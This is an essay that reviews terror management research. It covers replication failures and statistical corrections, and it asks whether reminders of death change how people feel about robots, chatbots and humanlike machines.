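*Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen, Benjamin and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough review so far. It covers between 643 and 825 experiments, depending on the analysis, and uses several methods to correct for unpublished failures. The main results differ a good deal, and Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* sets them out alongside its own reanalysis.

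| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PET-PEESE | Plots effects against their imprecision and extends the line to a perfectly precise experiment | About −0.1 standard deviations |
| Selection model | Estimates what share of non-significant results is missing and allows for them | About 0.36 standard deviations |
| P-curve | Looks at how far the significant results fall below the significance threshold | Successful experiments had about a 25% chance of succeeding again |
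| Z-curve | Fits a mixture of weaker and stronger experiments to the significant results | About a 19% chance for successful experiments, and 8% for all experiments, including unpublished ones |

Part of the disagreement is only apparent, because the methods estimate different things. PET-PEESE and the selection model estimate the average effect size, while p-curve and z-curve estimate how often the experiments would produce a significant result if repeated exactly. That rate can be low because the effect is tiny or because too few people took part.

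The rest comes from their assumptions. PET-PEESE treats the large effects in small experiments as a product of bias. If small experiments do produce larger effects, perhaps because a researcher in a laboratory holds people's attention better than a website does, the method will overcorrect and can even give a negative estimate. The selection model assumes that true effects follow a bell-shaped curve. When the published effects vary enormously and almost none are negative, the model must infer many negative effects that were never observed. It estimated an average effect of 0.36, with true effects ranging from −1.05 to 1.77, a range that covers almost any result a psychology study could report.

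Chen and colleagues conclude that some of the experiments detected real effects, but that most had too few participants and many individual findings may be spurious. They advise anyone planning a replication to expect a correlation of 0.18, equivalent to the selection model's estimate of 0.36 standard deviations, and to follow expert guidance on procedure strictly. They also suggest about 200 people per group, compared with an average of 28 in past experiments.

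Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist who helped develop z-curve, thinks even this is too generous. In Replication Index's *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, he reports what he takes to be a coding mistake. Researchers comparing two groups may report either *t* or *F*, which is the square of *t*. If *F* = 9, then *t* = 3, so entering 9 as *t* triples the apparent effect. Schimmack says this happened in the data for the two methods that estimate effect sizes, but not in the separately coded data for z-curve.

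When Schimmack ran the selection model on the z-curve data, the average effect fell to 0.17 standard deviations and most of the variation between experiments disappeared. Z-curve gave 0.12, and a regression similar to PET-PEESE gave 0.05. His three estimates are all very small. An experiment would need about 540 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.17.

Schimmack is not a neutral judge of z-curve, and he had to reconstruct the effect sizes by assuming that each experiment compared two equal groups. In his earlier post, he found 15 results too strong to explain by chance or selective reporting, which might be real effects, calculation errors or fraud. But Chen and colleagues shared their data, so anyone can check whether a number entered as *t* is really an *F*. If Schimmack is right about the coding, 0.36 is much too high, and the experiments on human uniqueness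 were even less likely to detect an effect of average size than the calculation above suggests.

### Thoughts of death without the defence

The 22-laboratory experiment by Rife and colleagues is the main success among the large replications. It tested an earlier step in the theory, whether writing about death brings death to mind at all. In the word puzzle, people who had written about death gave on average 0.17 more death-related answers than people who had written about dental pain, or about one extra word for every six people. Only two laboratories found a significant difference on their own, so the finding depends on the combined sample (3,447 people according to the abstract, 3,415 according to the results).

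This supports the link between the writing task and thoughts of death, but does not test the link between those thoughts and worldview defence. To reconcile their success with the failures elsewhere, Rife and colleagues suggest that thoughts of death may not lead people to defend their beliefs, or that a difference of a fraction of a word may reflect too small an increase in such thoughts to have that effect. They also mention that writing about any subject may make related words easier to think of. Someone who has just described a toothache probably finds it easier to complete a fragment as "tooth". To show that death is special, an experimenter would have to measure the same effect for other subjects and compare the results.

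Participants gave 0.20 more death-related answers without a delay than with one, which does not fit the idea that people first suppress thoughts of death. Steinman and Updegraff's 2015 analysis of earlier studies had found the opposite, that longer delays made death-related words more accessible.

A published commentary, *Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, argues that researchers added the suppression-and-rebound assumption after the fact to explain why worldview defence often appeared after a delay but not immediately. It says the contradiction is so serious that ignoring it would lead towards "degenerative science", in which researchers protect a theory from awkward results instead of learning from them.

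There is some contrary evidence in an earlier version of the review by Chen and colleagues, which analysed 860 published experiments and found more statistical power in those with several delay tasks. If that reflects a real difference, people defend their beliefs more when thoughts of death have become less accessible. A supporter of the theory could answer that some unconscious pressure grows while the thoughts fade. But then the word puzzle would not measure what drives the defence, and much of the theory's other evidence depends on that puzzle, including the finding that disgust brings death to mind when people have just read that they are animals.

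### Whether the replications were fair tests

Roy Baumeister has disputed terror management theory for decades, but he defends its experiments. *Multi-Site Replications in Social Psychology* (Baumeister, Bushman and Tice, 2023) reports that his laboratory has found the worldview-defence effect more than a dozen times, so he suspects that something is wrong with large replication projects. The paper reviews 36 such projects in social psychology, of which only four succeeded and only one found an effect as large as the original.

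Baumeister and his colleagues think participants in large replication projects often don't care enough about the task. A researcher testing a new idea has a strong reason to make people take it seriously, while a laboratory contributing a small share of a huge project mainly needs to finish. Many of the projects discarded between 20% and 40% of their data because people failed attention checks or made too many mistakes. Pyszczynski told Baumeister and his colleagues that his training had emphasised chatting with each participant first, to put them at ease and hold their attention.

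Low engagement may explain some of the failed replications, since the task asks people to contemplate their own death. Chen and colleagues also found that the estimates in Many Labs 4 were somewhat higher in laboratories that had taken the original authors' advice, although the difference was not reliable. But low engagement cannot explain every failure. The students in Barcelona took part in person, in groups of no more than ten, and the Norwegian students sat in laboratory booths. Sætrevik and Sjåstad read all the answers from their online experiment and judged 98% of them relevant to the question. The 22 laboratories ran their experiment online without supervision and discarded about a quarter of the participants, but still found that the task brought death to mind.

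Baumeister's dozen successes are also difficult to interpret without knowing how many experiments he attempted. If each experiment has a 50% chance of working, the chance of twelve successes in a row is about 1 in 4,000. Either the effect was considerably stronger in his laboratory, or there were failures too, or some of the analyses were flexible enough to make success more likely. His scepticism about the theory makes deliberate bias in its favour unlikely, but it doesn't remove the ordinary pressure to publish a positive result.

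*Multilab Replications Provide Theoretical and Methodological Insight*, a second commentary on the 22-laboratory study, similarly argues that worldview defence may need stronger thoughts of death than the standard questions produced. When people had to form words from a set of letters, only 23% of those who had just written about death produced even one death-related word. The commentary compares this with warming people's hands on a plate that never gets hot enough to hurt. The plate reliably makes them feel warmer, but it would be wrong to conclude from the lack of pain that heat has nothing to do with pain.

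However, about 80% of the experiments in the 2010 review used those same two questions. If they are too weak to trigger worldview defence, it is unclear how hundreds of earlier experiments found it. The commentary suggests that people engage less with online studies than they used to, or that the pandemic, under way during data collection, had changed how they responded to thoughts of death. Researchers could test both explanations by measuring death-related words and worldview defence in the same large, face-to-face experiment.

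### Other explanations of the effect

Even a reliable effect might not come from the fear of death. Thinking about death can also make people unsure of their future, make their efforts seem pointless, or make them feel that they need friends, and each of these effects is the basis of a rival explanation. Dental pain, a common comparison topic in these studies, is unpleasant but rarely has any of these effects.

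Some psychologists think people hold on to their beliefs more tightly when they feel uncertain about themselves or their lives. Hart's review cites experiments in which uncertainty alone produced worldview defence, so reminders of death do not seem to be necessary, though they might still have an effect of their own. Bassett and Sonntag's results from questions about animals slightly favoured death over uncertainty, but they measured disgust rather than belief.

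On another account, people are reacting to a loss of meaning. When something stops making sense, they reaffirm a belief that still does, whether or not the disruption has anything to do with death. The finding that a Carl Sagan passage about purpose removed the appeal of intelligent design after a death reminder fits this account well. But terror management theory also predicts this finding, since on that theory worldviews protect people from the fear of death by giving life meaning. When an experimenter takes meaning away without mentioning death, terror management theorists expect death-related words to come to mind more readily before people start defending their beliefs, whereas meaning theorists have no reason to expect that.

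A third explanation, coalitional psychology, is based on the need for allies. A person in any kind of danger benefits from having supporters, and praising one's group is a way of keeping them. If so, a death reminder should strengthen people's attachment to their group. It did not in the large American experiment by Sætrevik and Sjåstad, where people who had written about death scored 5.20 out of 7 for identifying as American and those who had written about toothache scored 5.28. When asked how they would divide a million-dollar lottery prize, those reminded of death allocated slightly less to friends and charities, 12.7% compared with 14.8%. This could equally reflect loyalty to close relatives or selfishness, because the remaining money included what people kept for themselves.

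The uniqueness essay could help separate this account from the others. Agreeing that humans are superior to animals is a poor way to win allies, because all possible allies and enemies are human. A reliable effect of death reminders on responses to that essay would therefore be hard for coalitional psychology to explain, but the students in Barcelona showed no such effect.

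## How a machine differs from an animal as a threat

Even if the experiments on animals had replicated well, they would not show how people reminded of death react to machines. Animals supposedly threaten people because they have mortal bodies, as humans do, whereas a computer running a chatbot does not eat, bleed or decay.

A chatbot resembles people in ways that no animal does. It writes essays, argues and tells jokes, which are the kinds of abilities people usually mention when they explain why they are more than animals.

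### Two senses of being human

*Dehumanization* (Haslam, 2006), a review of research on how people deny full humanity to one another, distinguishes two kinds of trait that are useful for describing the difference. The experiment with Australians later used the same distinction. Uniquely human traits, such as reason and self-control, are those people think animals lack. Human-nature traits, such as warmth, feeling and a will of one's own, are those people see as typical of humans and deeply rooted in them, whether or not animals share them.

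A trait can be unique to humans, part of human nature, both or neither. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* gives politeness as an example of a trait that is unique to humans but not part of their nature, and curiosity as an example of the reverse. Imagination is both, and timidity is neither. When Haslam and his colleagues had people rate personality traits in both ways, the two sets of ratings were unrelated or negatively related.

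People who seem to lack uniquely human traits remind others of animals, and people who seem to lack human nature remind them of machines. In a rapid sorting experiment, participants associated artists more with animals and businesspeople more with robots. Haslam links comparing people to animals with disgust, contempt and a sense that those people are lower, and comparing them to machines with indifference and a sense that they are distant or alien.

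The disgust questionnaires from the animal experiments would be a poor way to measure a threat from machines. Extending the animal finding to machines also raises a deeper problem. People can set themselves apart from animals by stressing reason and self-control, but a machine may seem to have plenty of both. To set themselves apart from the machine, they would have to stress feeling and spontaneity, which they share with animals such as dogs. According to terror management theory, that should remind them of the mortal body they are trying to forget.

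Haslam wrote about how people see other people, so his account does not settle how they react when a machine acquires human traits. Terror management theory supports at least four predictions about this reaction, which rest on different premises.

### Comfort in not being flesh

If animals disturb people only by reminding them that their own bodies are mortal, then likeness to a machine should not bring death to mind, because machines do not have mortal bodies. In that case, if people can also think of themselves as machine-like, they should find the idea more attractive after thinking about death.

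Goldenberg argues along these lines in *Immortal Objects*, a chapter of *Objectification and (De)Humanization* (2013), edited by Sarah Gervais. She argues that people treat women as objects, and many women treat themselves that way, because "objects are not alive, and therefore cannot die". An earlier article, *Of Mice and Men, and Objectified Women*, describes this as an ironic result of trying to be more than animals, since people who do so sometimes give up their human nature as well.

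Morris, Goldenberg and Heflick (2014), in *Trio of terror*, tested the idea by combining death reminders with reminders of reproduction. In one study, men and women saw a picture of a pregnant woman, or of the same woman in similar clothes when she was not pregnant. They then rated how well various traits described them and how much each trait was part of human nature. The researchers took a weaker match between the two sets of ratings to mean that people saw themselves as less human and more like objects.

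Women who had been reminded of death attributed less human nature to themselves after seeing the picture of the pregnant woman. Men did not, and the death reminder had no effect on people who had seen the other picture. In a second study, a female experimenter interrupted each woman after the writing task to ask for a tampon or, in the comparison group, a pencil. Asking for a tampon had the same effect as the picture of pregnancy, again only on women who had been reminded of death.

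The researchers also used an older questionnaire, which asks people to rank aspects of their bodies by importance. Scores run from −25, for someone who cares only about health and fitness, to 25, for someone who cares only about looks. In the pregnancy study, women who had been reminded of death and had seen the pregnant woman averaged 10.5, while the averages for the other three groups of women ranged from −2.5 to 4.6. In the tampon study, the difference was in the same direction but not significant. Women's scores were unrelated to how far they denied their own human nature, so wanting to look good and seeing oneself as a thing are apparently separate.

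One weakness of the newer measure is that anything that makes people answer less carefully also weakens the match between two sets of ratings. A woman who has just written about her own death and then had a stranger ask her for a tampon may simply be distracted. Neither result shows that seeing oneself as an object relieves the fear of death. To show that, researchers would need to find fewer death-related words in the puzzle afterwards.

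Gao and colleagues used only the questionnaire about looks in their Chinese experiments. In a study of 160 adults, a death reminder raised women's average score from −2.4 to 5.9 and men's from −8.3 to −2.4. In their later study with the two essays, the death reminder raised scores most among people who had read that humans resemble animals, as the theory predicts. But the reminder's overall effect in that study was about 0.8 standard deviations, more than twice the corrected average for the whole literature, so a replication would probably find a smaller effect.

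Gao and colleagues also questioned the assumption that women's bodies remind people of their animal nature more than men's do. They asked 112 people how animal-like various bodily features made a person seem. Male features (muscles, dense body hair and body odour) averaged 5.5 out of 7, and female features (breasts, menstruation and pregnancy) averaged 3.7. The two sets are not quite comparable, but if men's bodies seem just as animal-like, it is unclear why only women in the pregnancy study saw themselves as objects.

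Other experiments looked at how people see others. In *Beauty, Sex, and Death*, Morris (2016) found that when people were led to focus on a woman's appearance, a death reminder made them credit her with fewer human-nature traits. Morris also predicted that a death reminder would make people see a sexualised woman as more like an animal and change how aggressively they treated her, but found neither effect. Gao and colleagues mention another experiment, in which men reminded of death were drawn to plastic mannequins rather than real women.

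A mannequin is at least shaped like a humanoid robot, but the objects in this research are passive things to look at. W. W. Norton's *Why Does Objectification Occur?* compares the hairless model in a magazine to a statue. People may like the thought of being a statue or having an unageing body without liking a machine that responds to them or wanting AI systems to make decisions for them. A more direct test would repeat the two-essay experiment with one essay saying that humans are much like machines. If people find the likeness comforting, a death reminder should raise their ratings of that essay.

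### Rivals for what made humans special

A second prediction is that capable machines threaten people because they take over the abilities that made humans more than animals. Besides the theory's usual premises, this prediction assumes that people's sense of being more than animals weakens when a machine has those abilities.

Machines that reason may not weaken people's defence against the fear of death. Such a machine does not make dogs any better at reasoning, so humans are as far above dogs as they were before. If rank over animals protects people from the fear of death, a clever machine leaves that protection intact.

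The first of two better arguments is about souls. Many people take thought as a sign that the mind is more than the body, and so might outlive it. A machine that thinks would be evidence that thinking needs only matter. *Artificial Intelligence and Human Nature*, a New Atlantis essay critical of people who welcome the replacement of humans by machines, describes this step. It argues that once we define the mind by its outward performance, human distinctiveness becomes just one temporary biological arrangement among others.

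The other version is about achievement, which Becker saw as a route to lasting significance. A novelist may hope that her books will outlive her. If a machine can produce a good novel in an afternoon, her books may seem less likely to be remembered, and writing them may seem less of an achievement. On this version, the threat depends on the source of a person's self-esteem, so an essay-writing machine should bother an atheist novelist more than a religious nurse, whereas the version about souls implies the opposite.

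People can also respond by changing what they think makes humans special. In *Welcome To the Machine*, an essay inspired by Becker, Bornschein (2011) discusses a sentence that thinkers have tried to complete for centuries: "The human is the only creature that…" Machines have ruled out one ending after another. He describes the writer Brian Christian, who took part in a contest where judges tried to tell people from computer programs. Christian hoped that losing to a machine would push humans to become better friends, teachers, parents and lovers. In Haslam's terms, this is a retreat from uniquely human traits to human nature.

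This would be a small retreat for some people. Haslam cites Sherry Turkle's finding that many adults in the 1970s and 1980s already thought computers lacked the essence of human nature, which they took to be emotion, intuition, spontaneity and soul. People who believe that lose little when a computer learns to reason, but they would find it harder to dismiss a machine that seems affectionate.

Bornschein wonders whether anxiety about death is itself the best answer to what distinguishes humans from machines, since machines do not have it. But this answer makes a poor defence against the fear of death, because people could use it only by thinking about the fear they want to avoid.

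### Machines that bring death to mind

Some machines may remind people of death without challenging any belief about human abilities. A robot with pale artificial skin and a stiff face can look like a corpse. This prediction assumes only that a lifelike but lifeless body suggests death. It is a version of the argument about animals, because the robot disturbs people by resembling a human body that has died. It does not apply to a chatbot that exists only as text on a screen.

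Being replaced by a machine could also make people think about death. People who learn that a machine can do their job may realise that the world would carry on without them. But they may also worry about losing their income. An experiment would need to separate these effects, for example by comparing people's reactions to being replaced by a machine and by a cheaper human worker. If thoughts of death increase only with the machine, the loss of income cannot be the whole explanation.

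The replacement of humanity as a whole is a separate threat. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote in his book *Mind Children* (1988) of a future in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Anyone who takes comfort in humanity's survival would lose that comfort if they believed him and did not count the machines as human. A warning that AI might kill everyone is also a direct death reminder, and it would be just as effective if the machines were unintelligent and looked nothing like people.

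### Longer lives and mind children

Moravec looked forward to that future. He thought a person's identity lies in the pattern of activity in the head and body, and that a machine could continue the pattern. "If the pattern is preserved, I am preserved," he wrote. "The rest is jelly." He also complained about the effort it takes to satisfy bodily drives. He is a strong example of what Becker described, a symbolic self that resents its animal body.

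AI might offer literal immortality, or something close to it, by extending a person's own life through better medicine or by copying the mind into a computer. It might also offer symbolic immortality, if machines succeed humans as children succeed their parents. In either case, a death reminder should make AI more attractive.

Terror management researchers have studied the first form using indefinite life extension, the idea that medicine could stop people from dying of old age. In one experiment, a death reminder made people with little religious belief more favourable to life extension and less inclined to believe in an afterlife. In another, 360 atheists read about either an afterlife or medical life extension. A death reminder led those who had read about an afterlife to defend their secular beliefs more strongly, but not those who had read about life extension. Apparently the prospect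 of a longer life had already given the second group some of the protection their beliefs would otherwise provide.

These experiments are about medicine, so they apply to AI only if people expect AI to supply it. They also use the kind of death reminder that has replicated poorly. Surveys of attitudes to life extension suggest that people's existing beliefs also matter. Dolan (2020), in *Why do men support life extension technologies more than women?*, reports Uri Lifshin's finding that religiosity and attitudes to science explain part of the difference in support between men and women.

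*Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* found that people who did not believe in an afterlife, or were unsure about it, approved of copying a mind into a computer more than people who were certain of an afterlife. People who felt that their lives mattered in the grand scheme of the universe approved less, especially if they were unsure about an afterlife. Earlier research had linked approval to anxiety about death. These findings are consistent with the idea that the technology appeals to people who have no other answer to death, but correlations cannot show what causes what.

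However, one of the earlier findings fits the theory poorly. People who were more easily disgusted by sex approved of mind uploading less. If revulsion at the animal body made people want to leave it, they should have approved more. Religious people may be both more disgusted by sex and more opposed to uploading, which would explain the finding but not support the theory.

The second form of the promise depends on whether people regard machines as their descendants. The New Atlantis essay argues that they should not, because machine successors might have no interest in anything we value. It says that a lemur-like ancestor could not have imagined a good human life, and that these machines would be even further from us than we are from the lemur. This objection is strong against the claim that an uploaded mind would still be the same person, but weaker against the comparison with children.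 Parents take comfort in children who grow up to want quite different things, because all that matters psychologically is whether people feel that something of theirs continues.

This feeling would also change what people see as losing the future. Someone who sees AI systems as humanity's children may not mind if those systems shape the future, and a death reminder might then weaken the wish for humans to shape it. Whether such enthusiasm for AI would be discredited if it came from the fear of death is a separate question, which applies equally to the wish for humans to shape the future.

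### What each prediction implies

| Prediction | What it assumes | What a death reminder should do to attitudes to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness to machines is comforting | The mortal body is what makes likeness threatening, and people can think of themselves as machine-like | Make people readier to accept that humans resemble machines |
| Capable machines are rivals | People feel protected from death by abilities that machines now share | Lower ratings of AI that reasons, writes or makes art |
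| Some machines suggest death | The machine looks dead, or shows that people can be replaced | Lower ratings of corpse-like robots and of AI presented as a replacement, with little effect on other AI |
| AI offers a kind of immortality | People expect AI to lengthen their lives, or see it as their descendant | Raise ratings of AI and increase support for machine successors |

If death reminders made people like AI more, like it less or feel the same about it, a researcher could find a row of the table to explain the result. The predictions can also be true together. A humanoid robot that composes music and helps to cure cancer might attract, threaten and unsettle the same person, and the effects could cancel out. If researchers choose the explanation after they see the result, they haven't used the theory to predict it.

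### Whether people's worldviews settle the direction

A terror management theorist can best reply that the theory never implied that death reminders would affect everyone's attitude to AI in the same way. People reminded of death defend the worldview they already hold, so a researcher must measure that worldview first. A death reminder should make people who see technology as humanity's great project more favourable towards AI, and make those who believe that only humans have souls less favourable.

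The early experiments on bail, the study of evolution among science students and the results on life extension all give this some precedent.

But the reply gives up much of what made the argument from animals distinctive. That argument was supposed to apply to everyone with a body, whatever they believed. If the direction of the effect depends entirely on existing beliefs, AI becomes one more subject on which people defend their existing views, like patriotism or prostitution, and the result would not depend on whether machines decay. The larger tests of patriotism are also discouraging, since Sætrevik and Sjåstad found no stronger effect among conservatives.

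It is also hard to predict which belief a person will defend. A Christian engineer may believe in both the soul and technical progress. Terror management theorists might expect her to defend whichever she has been thinking about, but the review by Schindler and colleagues found little reliable support for a similar idea about social norms.

The reply can still be tested. A researcher could measure people's views of AI, register the prediction, and some weeks later remind half of them of death. If the theory is right, the reminder should make enthusiasts more favourable to AI and sceptics less so. Looking only at the average would miss this, because equal shifts in opposite directions cancel out.

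The number of participants needed depends on how far the two camps move. If the camps are equal in size and half of each receives the death reminder, the standard error of the difference between their reactions is about 4/√*N* standard deviations, where *N* is the total number of participants. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error. If enthusiasts moved up by 0.36 standard deviations and sceptics moved down by the same amount, about 240 people would be enough. With Schimmack's lower estimate of 0.17, the experiment would need nearly 1,100.

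## Experiments that connect robots and AI with thoughts of death

Very few experiments have involved both machines and thoughts of death. Some test whether seeing a robot brings death to mind, and others test whether a death reminder changes how people feel about a machine.

### A switched-off android

In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested that people like robots more as the robots become more humanlike, until the likeness is almost perfect and small flaws make the robot unsettling. Mori called this dip in liking the uncanny valley. In *Androids as an Experimental Apparatus*, MacDorman (2005) tested one possible explanation, that such robots remind people of death.

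He recruited 63 volunteers through an online gaming site. Of these, 31 saw a photograph of the head and upper chest of a female android. The android had no power and no lower body, and its eyes had rolled upwards. The other 32 saw a photograph of a young Asian woman. Everyone then looked at pictures of a network cable, coffee creamer and headphones, and answered eight memory questions, which served as the delay.

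Next they read speeches by two politicians, one charismatic and one more concerned with relationships, and comments by two foreign students, one who praised the participant's country and one who criticised it. Researchers had previously reported experiments in which death reminders made people favour charismatic leaders and people who praised their country.

The people who had seen the android leaned in the predicted direction on all ten questions. On nine-point scales, they rated the charismatic politician 5.8 for likeability, compared with 4.8 in the other group, and the critical student 4.0, compared with 4.9. They preferred the student who praised their country by 22 votes to 9, while the other group split 16 to 16. Answers varied too much for any one question to be convincing, but the total across all ten differed significantly between the groups, by about 0.54 standard deviations (p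 = 0.035).

An effect that large is suspicious, because the corrected estimates for writing about one's own death run from about 0.17 to 0.36, and a photograph that only hints at death should hardly have a larger effect. About 60% of the total difference also came from responses to the politicians, and liking a charismatic leader is a less direct sign of worldview defence than liking someone who praises one's country.

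The word puzzles gave a less clear result. Of seven possible death-related answers, people who had seen the android chose 1.75 on average, compared with 1.23 for the others, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.096). The difference was larger for words such as "weird" and "creepy" (3.0 compared with 2.1), and it was significant. So the android seemed strange to people, but it may not have made them think of death. If people reaffirm their beliefs whenever something stops making sense, strangeness alone could explain the ratings. To test this, MacDorman would have needed a third picture that was as strange as the android but did not suggest death.

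The weak result for death words is not strong evidence against the theory, though. A difference of half a word is about three times what Rife and colleagues found in 22 laboratories after people had written about their own death. Only 59 people completed MacDorman's puzzles, and they did so after the ratings, which typically took five to six minutes. According to the theory, defending one's worldview suppresses thoughts of death, so few such thoughts may have been left to measure by then.

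The choice of photograph is a bigger problem, because a severed head with rolled-up eyes looks like a corpse whatever it is made of. One participant commented that the woman seemed to be dead. In a later interview, another said the picture had immediately reminded her of death, and her two daughters said the same without prompting. A third objected that the thing could not be dead because it had never been alive. MacDorman accepts that his results apply only to this picture. They provide little evidence about working robots and even less about chatbots.

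### Working robots

In *Overcoming the Uncanny Valley*, Koschate, Potter and colleagues compared robots that differ in how human they look. In an online test, 95 people each looked at one of three robot heads for 30 seconds. ASIMO's looks like a white helmet with a black visor. Pepper's has large cartoon eyes and a small mouth. Jules's has artificial skin, eyebrows and hair. The participants then immediately did a word puzzle with six possible death-related answers. Those who had seen Jules gave an average of 3.97 of these answers, compared with 1.94 for ASIMO and 1.00 for Pepper.

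In the main study, 44 people sat opposite the real Jules and told it about one success and one failure in the life of someone they knew. For half of them, an experimenter behind a screen made the head smile or look sad to match the story. For the rest, it only blinked. People who had talked to the blinking head gave an average of 4.27 death-related answers, compared with 0.95 among those who had talked to the expressive one. Koschate and colleagues concluded that a lifelike robot makes people think of death because it looks alive but shows no feeling.

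It is hard to believe that a blinking robot could bring death to mind so much more than an instruction to imagine one's own death. The difference between the blinking and expressive heads is 4.1 standard deviations, and the difference in the number of words is about twenty times what Rife and colleagues found after an explicit death reminder. Leung, Chew and Caltabiano (2024), in *Do Pandemics Trigger Death Thoughts?*, found no significant effect of the standard reminder on the same kind of puzzle among 203 people, and suggested that the puzzle is not very sensitive. Someone needs to repeat the experiment before its results can count as strong evidence.

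Likeness to humans cannot fully explain the death-related words, because ASIMO, the least humanlike of the three robots, prompted more of them than Pepper. The expressive face removed most of the death-related answers but lowered ratings of uncanniness only from 4.7 to 4.2 out of 7. Koschate and colleagues accept that thoughts of death explain only part of why Jules is unsettling.

Most care robots look nothing like Jules. In *The effects of caregiving robots on mortality salience with the elderly*, an undergraduate thesis at James Madison University, Gruber (2020) tested whether they also remind people of death. Forty-two people aged 55 to 94 watched a video of either two plainly mechanical robots helping older people at home or a human caregiver at work. After a delay, those who watched the robots gave an average of 1.50 death-related answers, and those who watched the caregiver gave 1.55.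 A questionnaire about fear of death also showed no reliable difference.

Gruber set out to study elderly people in institutions, but recruited only 13 of the 42 participants at care facilities, and about half of the 42 lived in private homes. The video of the human caregiver was also a poor comparison, because it showed frailer people who needed help with dressing and eating, and may itself have brought death to mind. Several people who disliked robots refused to take part. If the two groups were equal in size, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more. It is good evidence that ordinary care robots don't have an effect like the one Koschate and colleagues reported for Jules, but it could easily have missed a small effect.

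### Death reminders and products with faces

Research in the other direction has mostly used household products, on the reasoning that people who have been thinking about death may want company and a product that looks a little human might provide some. This reasoning is unrelated to human uniqueness.

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers at a Turkish university tested whether thoughts of death affect how people respond to a machine that appears to have eyes. They used two pictures of the same tea and coffee machine, one with two buttons side by side like eyes and the other with one button above the other. Business students either read about deaths from the virus and wrote about their own death, or read and wrote about film awards. In the first experiment, 219 students each saw one version, and the death reminder had no reliable effect on how much they liked it or wanted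 to buy it. In the second, 172 students saw both versions and 83% chose the one with eyes, but the death reminder again made no reliable difference. The reminder did make students think of death, as those who received it gave an average of 1.02 death-related answers in a word puzzle, compared with 0.67 in the other group.

The researchers described both experiments as high-powered, but the first had high power only for a very large effect. It had a 96% chance of detecting the effect if the reminder of death raised liking for the machine with eyes by a full standard deviation and left liking for the other version unchanged. If the rise was 0.36 standard deviations, the chance was about one in four. The second experiment was more sensitive because each student rated both versions.

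*Anthropomorphic Design in Mortality Salience Situations* (2024) reports the opposite result from three experiments at Ningbo University in China, with 160 people in each. In the first, people who had imagined their own death rated a humanlike coffee machine 5.4 out of 7 and a plain one 2.8. People who had imagined having a tooth pulled rated the humanlike machine 3.4 and the plain one 3.9. The other two experiments used light sticks, and people again preferred the humanlike design after a death reminder.

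The figures the paper reports as standard deviations are evidently standard errors, since they match its test statistics only if read that way. Even after correcting for this, the death reminder raised liking for the humanlike coffee machine by about 4 standard deviations. With an effect that large, someone who had imagined dying would like the machine more than someone who had imagined the dentist in 998 out of 1,000 random pairings. This seems implausible, since attitudes to coffee machines surely depend on other things too. The effect for the light stick in the second experiment was about 1.4 standard deviations, which is still several times larger than the corrected average for death reminders.

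The Chinese participants also felt much worse after the reminder, whereas the judges in the early bail experiment reported no change in mood. If the effect is real, upset people may simply find a friendly-looking object comforting, in which case any other upsetting subject might have the same effect.

Both sets of experiments offer only indirect evidence about AI, because a coffee machine with eyes does not rival human abilities or make decisions. But if thinking about death made people defend human uniqueness, it should have made them like humanlike products less, and it did not do so in either country.

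### Surveys of existential anxiety

Surveys have asked about AI itself, but they do not randomly assign people to think about death. Alkhalifah, Bedaiwi and colleagues (2024), in *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)*, surveyed 300 people in Saudi Arabia and reported that 96% feared death in connection with advances in AI. They used a standard existential anxiety questionnaire and added a phrase about recent AI development before each statement, such as "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety."

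Nobody answered the questionnaire without the added phrase, so we cannot tell from the survey how many people would have admitted to fearing death anyway. The 96% also seems to include everyone who gave an anxious answer to either of two questions, since only 62% gave one to the second. Nearly half of the participants said they were unaware of recent developments such as ChatGPT, so they can hardly have been worrying about them. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026), however, describes a more recent online survey in which most people were optimistic about AI and rejected extreme negative views of it.

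Other surveys measure anxiety about AI and existential worry separately, then test whether the two are correlated. *It's Scary to Use It, It's Scary to Refuse It* (2025) surveyed 242 people recruited online and found a correlation of 0.51 between anxiety about AI and "annihilation anxiety", a deep fear of destruction or of losing oneself.

Neither of the paper's two sample statements for annihilation anxiety is about death, despite the name. One is about no longer feeling like oneself, and the other is about feeling threatened by social inequality. The same people also completed a questionnaire about how nervous they get before stressful events in general, and it correlated with anxiety about AI almost as strongly as annihilation anxiety did, at 0.45. With 242 people, each correlation has a margin of error of about 0.1. People who are generally anxious may simply be anxious about AI too.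 Annihilation anxiety was also unrelated to how much people used AI (a correlation of −0.06), which is a little surprising if daily contact with a clever machine weakens people's sense of being special.

Ermut's (2024) master's thesis, *The Interplay Between AI Exposure, Attitudes Towards AI, AI Anxiety*, may be the most useful of these surveys. Ermut gave 323 people in Turkey separate questionnaires about existential concerns (death, meaninglessness and loneliness), anxiety over AI and general attitudes to AI. People with more existential concerns were slightly more anxious about AI, with a correlation of 0.23, or about 5% of variation in common. They did not think worse of AI, as the correlation with attitudes was only 0.02. If fear of death leads to hostility to AI, existential concerns should have some link with attitudes, unless opposite effects among enthusiasts and sceptics cancel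 each other out.

In *Beyond Fear and Feelings Toward Technological Singularity*, Coelho, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) asked 159 people about the prospect of AI surpassing humans. People could fear that prospect for many reasons besides fear of their own death.

### AI as an actual danger

Even a strong correlation between fear of death and fear of AI would not show that the first causes the second in the way terror management theory proposes. Some people fear AI because they think it could kill them, for example by helping terrorists make a virus or by escaping human control. They could score high on both questionnaires without any need to feel superior to machines.

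Researchers could ask people how likely they think AI is to cause mass deaths and adjust for the answers. But people answer such questions imprecisely, so the adjustment would remove only part of this belief's influence. General nervousness would remain as another common cause.

Random assignment solves most of this problem, because people assigned to write about death will not, on average, have been more nervous or better informed about AI beforehand. But after writing about death, people may still give a lower rating to a technology they consider lethal out of ordinary caution. An experiment on human uniqueness should therefore ask about AI that could not plausibly hurt anyone, such as a program that writes novels.

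### The missing experiment

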